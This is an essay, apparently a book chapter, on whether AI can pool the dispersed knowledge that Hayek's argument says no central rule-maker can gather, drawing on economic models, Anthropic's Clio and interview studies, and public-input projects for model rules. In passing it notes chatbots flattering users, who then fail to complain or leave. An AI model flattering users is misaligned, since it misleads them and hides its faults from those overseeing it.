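*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when scores are learned from many people's preferences, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, they rank answers as a Borda count would. This voting rule ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on getting into college. The chatbot asks its customers, who mostly come from high-income families, whether they want to see information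 about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

Suppose 80 in every 100 customers are well off, and the chatbot has room for one of three topics. The other two topics and the values in this table are invented.

| Topic | Value to a well-off student | Value to a poor student | Average value | Average share preferring it to another topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
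| Campus visits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

On average, information about the grant is worth ten times as much as the essay tips. But everyone prefers essay tips to campus visits, and 80% prefer them to the grant, so the essay tips get the highest Borda count and the grant gets the lowest. A poor student may be unable to afford college without the grant, yet she can only choose it over the essay tips, and her choice counts no more than a rich student's mild preference the other way. If the grant were worth only 3 to her instead of 100, she would make the same choices, so no analysis of the comparisons could show the developer how much she needs it.

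A developer who knew each student's income could show every student the right topic. For cases where such facts are missing, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a scoring model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that something outside the data is dividing people. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, and the method detected the conflict. In the college example, the developer could use it to learn that students disagree about the grant, but somebody would still have to find out that income was the reason.

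*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count may also pass over an option that would beat every other one head to head. Say 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Then A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B wins the Borda count with an average of 70% to A's 60%, because everybody prefers B to C. If the developer had left C out, A would have won. So whoever chooses the answers that people compare can change the result even if nobody's preferences change. The comparison with voting is only approximate, though, because voters choose from a fixed list, while a chatbot has countless possible answers and changes as the data come in.

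### What votes, discussion, lawsuits and departures bring in

Other institutions collect different parts of what people know.

| Institution | What it elicits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | How voters rank the options on the ballot | Their reasons, how much they care, and options that nobody listed |
| Deliberation | Reasons, local facts and new options | People who are absent, silent or not believed |
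| Liability claims | Harms that a victim can see, prove and trace to somebody | Unnoticed harms, harms too small to sue over, and most moral concerns |
| Exit | Dissatisfaction, including kinds that people can't explain | The reason for it, harm to others, and the views of people with nowhere to go |

Liability comes closest to creating a price. If courts make developers pay for a certain kind of harm, insurers may charge more to cover products that are likely to cause it, and even an executive who doesn't care about the victims will notice the cost. Lawsuits are also harder to ignore than complaints. The Australian government could ignore complaints about Robodebt for years, but it had to respond to Deanna Amato's test case. But courts usually act after the harm, and they are little help to a patient who never learns that a biased risk score kept her out of a care programme.

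Exit requires the least of people. A user who finds a chatbot's manner unpleasant can leave without saying why, so even knowledge that she can't put into words has some effect. But the company learns only that she has left. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in 1970 that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and the company then loses the complaints that might have led to improvements. People also can't escape a worldwide rule by switching to another chatbot, and those who enjoy a chatbot's flattery don't want to leave.

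Voting and deliberation make up for some of each other's weaknesses. In a discussion, the nurse can explain what she has noticed on her ward, and somebody may suggest a rule that wasn't on any ballot. A vote afterwards gives equal weight to those who were too shy to speak. Discussion is slow and usually involves few people, though AI may let many more take part.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2006 that democracy can pool dispersed knowledge by combining these methods. She favoured Dewey's view of democracy as an experiment, in which people with different experience discuss a problem, vote on a policy, and then use elections and protests to report how it turned out. Her case study drew on the economist Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry groups in South Asia.

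These groups managed their local forests, much as an admirer of Hayek might recommend, but men dominated the groups. Women gathered most of the firewood and fodder, so they knew a great deal about what households needed from the forest. When a group closed its forest to let the trees recover, women often had to walk much further for fuel or take it in secret. The men who made the rules could have learned this from their own families, but women's knowledge had little influence on the groups' decisions.

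Anderson's case shows that an institution can be local and still waste local knowledge, but it doesn't by itself show that including women leads to better decisions. Agarwal later compared groups in parts of India and Nepal and found that forests had improved more where women made up a larger share of the governing committee. This isn't proof, since groups that welcome women may also differ in other ways. But premise 4 needs evidence like this, which compares more and less inclusive versions of the same institution.

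### When a more inclusive process uses more knowledge

Premise 4 holds if the additional people know something the designers don't and what they report can change the decision. The first condition fails for harms that show up only in a hospital's database or a developer's logs. It is also hard to meet when the clauses are separate and people can easily state their views, since the twelve could learn much the same from a survey. The second condition failed in the forestry groups, and fails in any consultation whose organisers have already made up their minds.

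A worldwide referendum on the medical rule would probably not meet either condition well. A more promising process would let each health district choose among a few versions of the rule and change its choice later. Nurses and pharmacists could report problems to a local board that has to reply, and patients could sue over serious harms. The twelve could set this up themselves, but from then on other people could change the rule.

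Local boards would still miss some knowledge. A board might dismiss what a nurse tells it as easily as a central committee of twelve would, or copy the neighbouring district without thinking. But a pharmacist who knows something important about her morphine stock would have to persuade only a few people who live nearby and can check her shelves, instead of a distant committee that has to set one rule for everybody.

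## The reply that AI could bring the knowledge to the centre

The pharmacist would not have to persuade anybody if the twelve designers could learn what is on her shelves without her. Suppose an AI system reads every hospital's records, talks with every patient who uses it, and detects that people in one district keep asking where they can get morphine. Premise 3 of the knowledge argument, that no small group can gather enough of the dispersed knowledge, might then be false.

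Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make this reply precise in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They assume AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, and ask who should then control a firm's assets. They think AI can turn what local people know into data that a headquarters can copy, and lets the headquarters process far more data than human managers could.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

In a simple example, a chain has a headquarters and two cafés, each with its own manager. All three parties can put in effort that no contract could specify in advance, such as a manager spending a week learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the money the chain has made, and each one's share depends partly on what they could earn without the others. People who keep only part of what their effort brings in tend to put in too little, so the chain does best under the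 ownership arrangement that gives them the strongest reasons to try.

The business has two parameters. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which the value of extra effort rises when it applies to both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the value of a manager's effort when she runs her café alone, as a fraction of its value when she runs it with headquarters. It ranges from 0, if she can do nothing alone, to 1.

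The model divides the money by the Shapley value, a standard rule that pays each party the average amount it adds when it arrives, taken across every possible order of arrival. A manager arrives before headquarters in half of these orders, after headquarters but before the other manager in one sixth, and last in one third.

Say that the manager's week of research adds $600 to what she and headquarters can earn from her café, and that α is 0.5, so it would add $300 if she ran the café alone. (These figures are invented.) If she owns the café, she can expect

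1/6 × 600 + 1/2 × 300 = $250

from the week, plus a third of what it adds when all three work together. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, but her research with headquarters now pays off in both. She can expect 1/6 × 600λ, or 100λ dollars, plus the same third. So central ownership gives her the stronger reason to do the research when λ is above 2.5. In general the threshold is 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above the threshold central ownership makes the whole chain more productive. It may do so below the threshold too, if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

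Hayek's point applies if a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood and she cannot pass that knowledge on. A headquarters that owns both cafés can then run only the one whose manager is cooperating, so her research no longer pays off in both. Leaving out the third that is the same in each case, she can expect $100 from her week under central ownership and $250 under local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentive to invest either way, so local ownership is better, however large the coordination gain would have been.

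If AI can copy the manager's knowledge, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge that makes it useful. The threshold of 1 + 3α applies again, and central ownership is better whenever coordination matters enough.

Some firms began bringing knowledge to the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to its headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. These are good examples of data replacing a local manager's judgment. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point out that the four largest American retailers' share of the market has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but this is weaker evidence because it measures the firms' size, not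 who makes the decisions inside them. Walmart also plans inside a market, where it learns what things cost from its suppliers' prices and its customers can shop elsewhere.

### How much headquarters can take in

A headquarters that has all the data may still be unable to think about it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N local units, of which headquarters can process only K. Only those K units produce the coordination gain. If the units are alike, central ownership is better when

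λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.5, the second bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 11/9, or about 1.61. A headquarters that can process only two of the ten needs a coordination gain above about 8.06. The threshold falls to 3.22 if AI lets it process five, and to 1.61 if AI lets it process all ten. So a chain with a coordination gain of 2 would exceed the threshold only if AI raised K to nine or ten.

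Once K equals N, more computing power makes no difference, and the threshold depends mainly on how much the managers can do alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so if λ is 3 and K is 2, the formula cannot show whether central or local ownership is better. The model also assumes that coordinating a café with one other brings the same gain as coordinating it with nine, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit is a strong assumption.

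They concede other limits. People are still better at reading faces and voices, and rare situations leave little data to learn from. Local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, when somebody has to react quickly. People may simply want a human judge or therapist. They also write that human preferences are a kind of knowledge that machines "may always struggle to learn perfectly", especially unusual ones. They expect most of these limits to shrink as AI improves, and they think anyone who disagrees is doubting their starting assumption. But the difficulty of learning preferences matters more for a settlement than for a café. A café chain loses little if it misjudges the few customers who like peppermint ice cream, but the patient who wants to hear nothing until his daughter's wedding has only one chance to get what he wants.

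### From a firm to a settlement

The model ranks ways of owning a firm by how much the firm makes. We would need several further assumptions to apply it to an AI settlement.

Everyone in the model wants money, which they can divide. Patients under the medical rule disagree about what a good outcome is, so there is no agreed total for coordination to increase. The parties in the model also choose the ownership arrangement together, before anybody invests. A manager who would lose by central ownership could presumably ask for compensation first, whereas the people bound by a settlement may have no say. A headquarters that treats its managers badly may also lose them to other employers, but a project with a decisive lead in AI would not face that risk.

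The coordination gain, λ, is still a rough guide to which matters suit central control. Little is gained when hospitals in Oslo and Nairobi give dying patients the same answer, so λ is close to 1 for the medical rule. It would be very large for a ban on helping people make pathogens, because one country without a ban could undermine the bans everywhere else. The fact that knowledge has become easy to move is therefore a reason to centralise the ban but not the medical rule.

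Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that whether centralisation is harmful will depend on how people hold power to account, and they warn that owners of large AI systems could gain influence over public debate. They don't use their model to recommend any form of government.

### Knowledge that travels outward

AI can also carry the centre's knowledge to everyone else. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, points out that a chain's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains. Many local decisions, meanwhile, already follow a manual. A restaurant owner with very capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. He also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in a product innovation challenge.

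In the formula, his argument means that α goes up if AI lets a manager do more on her own. With ten cafés that headquarters can process fully, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the threshold from 1.61 to 2.1, so a chain with a coordination gain of 2 would clear the threshold before the change but not after it. AI therefore affects both sides of the inequality, and we cannot tell from the model which effect will be stronger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but they expect central control to keep its advantage where units depend heavily on one another.

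Goldfarb's point weakens one reason for leaving decisions about the medical rule to experts at the centre. The twelve designers have read the literature and can order a national register. A district board with a good AI system could draw on the same literature and analyse the same register, and its members would also know about the morphine.

Much depends on who has the AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread quickly, as the internet did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. But a board that rents its AI from a developer works within the developer's rules. Goldfarb recognises this but thinks competition and freely available models would limit developers' power. He also warns that spreading capable AI widely would give more people the means to carry out cyberattacks and make advanced weapons, which is a reason for central control unrelated to dispersed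 knowledge.

### Getting people to show what they know

In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib grant that AI may get better than markets at combining the knowledge people have revealed (aggregation). They doubt that it could replace markets in getting people to reveal that knowledge (elicitation). Much of what workers and consumers know is tacit, and they reveal it only when they choose among real products at real prices.

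This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the centre only needs more storage and faster chips. It is less convincing against an AI system that learns from examples of what people do, as self-driving cars did. A medical assistant that talks with a patient every day could notice which questions she asks twice, which answers she cuts short, and when she hands the phone to her son. It might learn more about her wishes than a price or a ballot would reveal.

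When AI learns from behaviour, somebody still has to interpret what people do, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows how easily a company can mistake enjoyment for benefit. People who know they are being watched may also change what they do. A patient may stop asking revealing questions if she suspects that they will help to shape a worldwide rule, or that her insurer will see them.

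A more basic problem is that the centre can learn only from choices it leaves people free to make. If a detailed rule requires the AI to give every patient an accurate prognosis, no patient can choose between a frank answer and a gentle one, and the AI will have little to observe. A framework rule that let patients decide would reveal far more about what they want. Even designers who cared only about gathering knowledge would therefore have a reason to leave more choices open.

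Goldstein and Salib argue further that an AI planner could not improve on a market even in principle. Under standard assumptions, such as the absence of monopolies and pollution, a competitive market already reaches an outcome in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. That argument doesn't carry over to AI settlements, because nobody trades the clauses of a settlement.

### Knowledge that comes from trying

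Even complete data about the present might not be enough for a planner. Phelan and Wenzel (2023), in *Big Data, Quantum Computing, and the Economic Calculation Debate*, imagine a planner with no limits on the volume, speed or variety of available data. They conclude that this would not solve the planner's problem, because markets do more than pool information scattered over times and places. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that planning would change the economy the planner is trying to model, since people's plans and preferences depend partly on the market that planning would replace.

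Both defend markets, but a similar difficulty arises with rules for AI, because people work out many of their responses to a new rule only after it takes effect.

One answer from defenders of central planning is that a powerful enough AI could simulate the process, with millions of artificial people reacting to a rule and to one another. The Cosmos Institute replies that no such system exists and that anyone who thinks one is possible should have to prove it. That seems fair for now, though it depends on the state of the technology.

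A better answer is that if knowledge comes from trying things, the centre can try things too, rather than simulate them. Suppose the twelve randomly assign 5,000 patients to each of four versions of the medical rule, and an AI system records whether each patient mentions pain. If 60% do under one version and 57% under another, the gap is about three times as large as chance would typically produce, so the version probably makes a difference. With enough patients, the twelve might have this result within weeks and could start another trial straight away. They would learn something that no consultation could have told them, because no one knew it before.

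Trials like these greatly weaken Hayek's claim about discovery, at least for effects that appear quickly and that somebody has thought to measure. The twelve would not learn from this one that eldest sons were reading the answers first unless they had already thought to ask. They would also miss effects that appear only at full scale. And some questions are too dangerous to test, because letting a few companies build a dangerous AI system to see what happens could harm everyone.

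Trials run by the centre also differ from competition in who chooses what to try. Akio Morita was able to launch the Walkman against his colleagues' advice because he had the authority. If one committee approves every trial, ideas that look silly to the committee never get tested. An AI system could suggest unusual ideas, but if AI models are as alike as they were in the Meta study, a centre that relied on them might end up with a narrow range of ideas. Asking the models for variety would probably help, but ideas that neither the committee nor the AI could see any point in would still go untested.

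### Whether a centre that knows should decide

Suppose the defenders are right, and a central AI system has as much knowledge of side effects, local harms and values as everybody outside it combined. Premise 3 would then be false and the knowledge argument would fail, but it wouldn't follow that the centre should decide.

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to people on the spot because they had the knowledge and could not easily pass it on. If AI can copy that knowledge anywhere, it is no longer a reason to decide in one place rather than another. The district board could know what the twelve know, so the choice of who decides would have to depend on something else. In the café model that is the gain from coordination. For a settlement it could also be consent, speed, or who would suffer from a wrong decision.

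Another problem is that the knowledge would reach the centre's computers without reaching the people in charge. If the AI system had held a million conversations with patients, each 1,000 words long, the twelve would need almost two years to read them, even if they divided them up and read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, without a day off. In practice they would read a summary, and the AI would decide what to leave out. They could trust its judgment, which would leave many of the decisions to the AI, or they could check a small sample and remain ignorant of most of the rest.

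Knowing about a harm also doesn't give anyone a reason to prevent it, as Robodebt showed. Goldstein and Salib describe a political science theory that leaders spend public money in whatever way keeps them in power most cheaply. A dictator who depends on a few supporters can buy them off with private favours. An elected leader who needs millions of votes does better by paying for things that benefit everybody, such as roads and schools. If the theory is right, better data would help the dictator reward his supporters more efficiently.

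Goldstein and Salib concede that AI may weaken one traditional argument for democracy, which is that many voters together judge better than a few experts. If predictions become very accurate, voters will have less to add. Goldstein and Salib put more weight on democracy's ability to correct errors. For that, voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people responsible, without working out the best policy in advance. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in future, because there will be more uncertainty about policy and bad rulers could last much longer.

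A defender of central control might reply that a centre which knew everything would notice its own mistakes before anyone else did. That is true, but people outside the centre could not be sure that it knew everything. The power to amend a settlement is therefore worth having as insurance if there is a reasonable chance that the centre is less well informed, or less well-meaning, than it looks.

States may be tempted to centralise well before their knowledge is good enough. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay commented that it set too high a bar, because even if perfect planning is impossible, a state with cameras, sensors and language models could plan far more than states do today and do significant damage in the process.

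### Whether people keep learning what they no longer use

Central control might also reduce the amount of knowledge there is to collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that people will have less reason to invest in their own skills, and their model shows when this could happen. With α at 0.5, central ownership gives the café manager more reason to do her research if λ is above 2.5. If λ is 1.5, she can expect $150 from her week instead of $250, so she learns less about the neighbourhood. Central ownership may still be the more productive arrangement because of headquarters' own effort.

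Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a related loss. When a doctor works hard on a difficult case for her patient's sake, she learns about that patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to what doctors in general know. If AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she can make a good decision with less effort, but she also adds less to general knowledge. General knowledge then declines, and in their model knowledge about one patient is worth nothing without it.

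They measure general knowledge by its precision, X, which is high when people's uncertainty is low. If each generation's effort adds E to it, and D is the uncertainty that new developments create in the meantime, the next generation inherits

1 / (D + 1/(X + E)).

With invented values of X = 2, E = 2 and D = 0.25, the next generation inherits 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, so general knowledge holds steady. If AI advice halves people's effort, so that E is 1, general knowledge falls to 1.71 after one generation and would eventually settle at about 1.56 if E stayed at 1. But effort is less worthwhile when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so E falls further, and X falls with it. If this continues, general knowledge disappears, which the paper calls knowledge collapse.

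In the model, general knowledge collapses only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people sharply cut back their effort when they get it. The cost of effort *e* is *e*^*k*/*k*. A very small stock of general knowledge tends to grow again when *k* is above 1.25 and to dwindle to nothing when *k* is below it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) rightly stresses that this is a conditional mechanism, not a forecast. As some evidence that people do cut back, the paper cites research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for the same help.

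Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every generation in the model consists of identical people and that the generations never overlap. She argues that including an older generation would change the results about stability. It might, since experienced people can pass on what they know even when the young make less effort, but only if the young work alongside them. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar mention a 2025 model by Ide in which firms automate entry-level jobs, novices no longer learn from experts, and tacit knowledge is lost between generations.

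In the knowledge-collapse model, people put less effort into learning because AI advises them, although they still make the decisions. People who no longer made the decisions would have even less reason to learn, so the effect could well be stronger under a centrally designed settlement, though the model does not test this extrapolation. The model gives no reason to object to pooling knowledge as such, because in the model better sharing of what people have learned always makes them better off and makes collapse less likely.

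Sharing knowledge through an AI can cause problems when what people know already comes from the AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one imperfect observation and repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's beliefs and gives people a summary, which they combine with what they already believe. If the system updates too quickly, it learns mostly from beliefs it has already shaped, and it can magnify the majority's influence. Given realistic uncertainty about who listens to whom, no way of weighting the training data then reliably improves on having no AI. Separate local systems, trained on people who know about a particular place or topic, do improve learning. Replacing them with one global system leaves people worse informed about at least one topic,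 though that loss might be small compared with the gains elsewhere.

A central AI system could therefore look excellent in its first year, while it draws on what people learned when they still had to make decisions themselves, but be much less well informed by its thirtieth. This matters a great deal for an arrangement meant to last. The loss would probably be uneven, because people pick up some knowledge by doing their jobs. The pharmacist will still know when she runs out of morphine, since she has to order more. But if the AI answers every question about time, and the nurse's conclusions can't change its answers, she has little reason to work out that a patient is really asking about pain.

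## What AI systems have learned so far about people's experience and values

Companies and researchers have used AI to read conversations, interview people, turn public opinion into rules, mediate between people who disagree, and simulate people who aren't there. These projects give some evidence about which kinds of knowledge AI can reach, though none was designed to test premise 3 of the knowledge argument, that no small group can gather enough of the dispersed knowledge. AI can now collect scattered facts and stated opinions fairly easily, but tacit knowledge and the values people have yet to form are proving harder.

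### Reading conversations

In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic introduced a system that finds patterns in millions of conversations with Claude without anybody having to read them. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an AI model first notes what the user asked for in each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar conversations and summarizes each group. It drops groups with few users or few conversations (fewer than 50, for example), and a model grades the remaining summaries for privacy.

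Clio can show what large numbers of people are doing with Claude, and it can be run again the next month to update facts that have gone out of date. It is much less suited to finding local harms. If 30 patients in one district asked Claude where to get morphine, their conversations might form a group that Clio would drop for being too small, or they might be merged into a large group about pain relief. A summary that named the district would also get a poor privacy grade, because the lowest grade is for summaries with direct identifiers such as names and locations.

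A health ministry could lower the threshold for group size and keep the place names, but that would make it easier to work out who is in each group. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from Clio's output even with its present protections. Local knowledge is often knowledge about a few identifiable people, so a centre that wants more of it has to reduce their privacy, however fast its computers are.

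Anthropic later applied similar methods to values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week, kept about 308,000 in which Claude had to exercise some judgment, and catalogued 3,307 values that Claude expressed in them. It mainly studied Claude's values. It also looked at users' values, but only those that came up while people were asking Claude for something, and a woman who asks for help with her tax return reveals very little about how she would want to be told that she is dying.

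Observation is most useful for problems that nobody thought to ask about. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however much its developer has tested it. The paper describes how OpenAI can use reasoning models to detect from users' reactions that a model has done something wrong, and then to diagnose the fault. This captures some knowledge that didn't exist before launch, but it depends on users reacting, and those who enjoy a chatbot's flattery may not react to it.

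Conversations with one AI product contain nothing from people who don't use it. For example, an eldest son who reads his father's prognosis on the family phone but types nothing leaves no trace in them. They also don't show what users do afterwards, which is one reason Anthropic gave for starting to interview users.

### Interviews with 80,508 people

Anthropic (2025) first tried its AI interviewer, a version of Claude, on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork websites. They included 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Claude drafted an interview plan, researchers edited it, and Claude then questioned each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting as it went. Researchers analysed the transcripts with AI tools.

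People told the interviewer things they kept from their colleagues. In the general sample of 1,000 workers, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker said nothing when a colleague declared that they hated AI, and told nobody at work how they did their own job. A staff discussion would probably not have revealed this, so a private interviewer can sometimes uncover knowledge that deliberation misses.

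The interviewer did less well with tacit knowledge. A microbiologist explained that working with one bacterial strain meant starting various steps when the cells reached specific colours, and that the differences "have to be seen to be understood". Anthropic learned from this that the skill exists, but not how to recognise when to start the next step. A camera in the laboratory might capture more of it. Because the interviewer worked only with text, it also missed the tone of voice and facial expressions that a good human interviewer would notice.

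People's descriptions of how they use AI didn't quite match other evidence of what people do. In interviews, 65% described their use as mainly collaborative and 35% as mainly handing over tasks. In Anthropic's analysis of actual Claude conversations, 47% of tasks were collaborative and 49% were handed over. The two samples contained different people, and some may have reworked Claude's answers after the conversation ended, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed themselves. Although 97% of interviewees felt that the interview had captured their thoughts well, this may not mean their descriptions were accurate, because someone can be sincerely happy with a description of their work that a recording would contradict.

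The larger study followed almost immediately. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries were interviewed, in 70 languages, during one week of December 2025. One person conducting these 10- to 15-minute interviews for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would have needed roughly seven to ten years. For scattered knowledge that people can put into words, this is strong evidence against premise 3. The twelve designers of the medical rule could use such interviews to hear from more patients in a week than they could meet in their lifetimes.

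The twelve could have guessed most of the main results. Claude sorted the answers, and the most common main wish (19%) was to do better work by giving routine tasks to AI. The most common worry was unreliable answers from AI (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%).

The follow-up questions were more informative. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about their families. A tick-box survey would have recorded only a wish to automate email. Some of these people may have worked out what they wanted while talking, as Dewey thought people do. A sceptic could reply that almost anyone asked for the deeper hope behind a wish to finish work sooner will mention their family, so the question partly produced the answer. Both explanations are probably true of some of the 80,508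 interviewees.

The study's interviewees also shared what they knew about other people. Educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average interviewee to have seen AI weaken somebody's thinking firsthand, presumably in their students. Students may be the last to notice this in themselves, just as a nurse may notice that a patient is keeping quiet about pain before the patient thinks to report it.

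Although the AI speaks 70 languages, it interviewed only active Claude users who had found Claude useful enough to keep using it. Based on Anthropic's rounded figures, about 29% of them lived in North America, which has roughly 5% of the world's people, and about 2.5% lived in sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15%.

People who don't use AI have different concerns from those who do. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Among people who didn't use AI at all, 70% worried that it would lead to job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it daily at work. Similarly, 62% of people who never used AI at work feared becoming mentally dependent on it, compared with 46% of those who used it there daily. The survey took place online, so it missed people without internet access, who may be the hardest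 for any AI system to learn about.

The two studies also show how much the form of a question affects the answers. Only about 25% of North American interviewees brought up jobs or the economy, while 54% of Americans who used AI daily at work counted as worried about job loss when it appeared on a list of 20 possible harms. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the method. An interviewee has to think of the worry, while a survey respondent only has to say they are somewhat worried. Neither figure is the true amount of worry, and anyone who turns such results into a rule has to decide which to use.

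Anthropic says it will use the December interviews for research, publications and improving its models and services, but the interviewees have no vote on what it changes. In the YouGov survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and 43% trusted independent experts.

### Public input to the companies' rules

Two companies have used public input to write rules for their models. Anthropic did so first, in 2023, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. They asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. *C3AI* (2025) outlines how the researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the resulting constitution.

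*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) credits four people with turning the public's statements into principles. They may have done this very well, but if a participant's statement depended on something particular to her life, they had to recognise why it mattered in order to preserve it. According to *C3AI*, nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any given principle, so information could also have been lost after the principles were finished.

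*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the model trained on the public's constitution performed as well as or better than the one trained on Anthropic's. It also warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, since principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. But a written constitution is easier to understand and debate than the choices of anonymous raters. In the college example, a poor student could at least read it and see that it never mentioned grants.

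OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar project for the company's Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their views in their own languages. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on contested subjects and gave reasons.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers as the Spec seemed to require. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would have scored 50%. The participants never reviewed the Spec, so the figure doesn't measure how many people approve of it. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model may also have agreed with people partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec, because it had learned from data about human preferences. Disagreements clustered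 around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher realised from one conversation that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, even though people's reactions contained the knowledge. This is only one case, from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. OpenAI also points out that a researcher can't keep reading everything as the number of participants grows.

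OpenAI's internal reviewers chose which proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, but rejected more tailored political content and put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, although participants supported both. The 27 October version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) fits this account. It permits political content for a general audience, forbids content designed to manipulate the views of particular people or groups, and restricts erotica while the company explores a "grown-up mode".

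OpenAI had a defensible reason to overrule its participants on politics. The participants considered one request at a time, and nothing in the exercise prompted them to consider a million tailored messages being sent at once. Harm that appears only at scale is hard to see from a single conversation, just as no single patient could see the bias in the hospital algorithm. But OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds after hearing this reason.

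Public input was also less likely to change the rules that matter most. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's chain of command, and the rule against political manipulation is at the top. Elsewhere OpenAI presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, but in this first round the company kept the right to decide.

The same participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could write their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) cleaned up these criteria and released about 15,000 of them, covering 986 requests. They also made a condensed version that keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request and leaves out any that conflict.

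One request is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria includes one for giving the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice, and another for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The condensed list includes neither. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and some simple analogies, which are sensible but not specific to Senegal.

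Participants' own criteria were at a further disadvantage because nobody else saw or rated them. In the score based on the full list, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as an equally well-rated one that a single person wrote. This is a reasonable guard against eccentric suggestions, but it also disadvantages anyone who knows something the researchers didn't think to list.

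In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, a given person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs.

The condensed list left out most of what people had written, yet it did as well as the full list on this second measure, at 76% to 75%. But the measure is agreement with the crowd, which would hardly fall if the list lost a point that only a few people knew to make. Hitzig and colleagues say that the condensed version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

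### A mediator for people who disagree

The best-known experiment with AI in group discussion is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in small groups, and each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and combined these predictions to pick one. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

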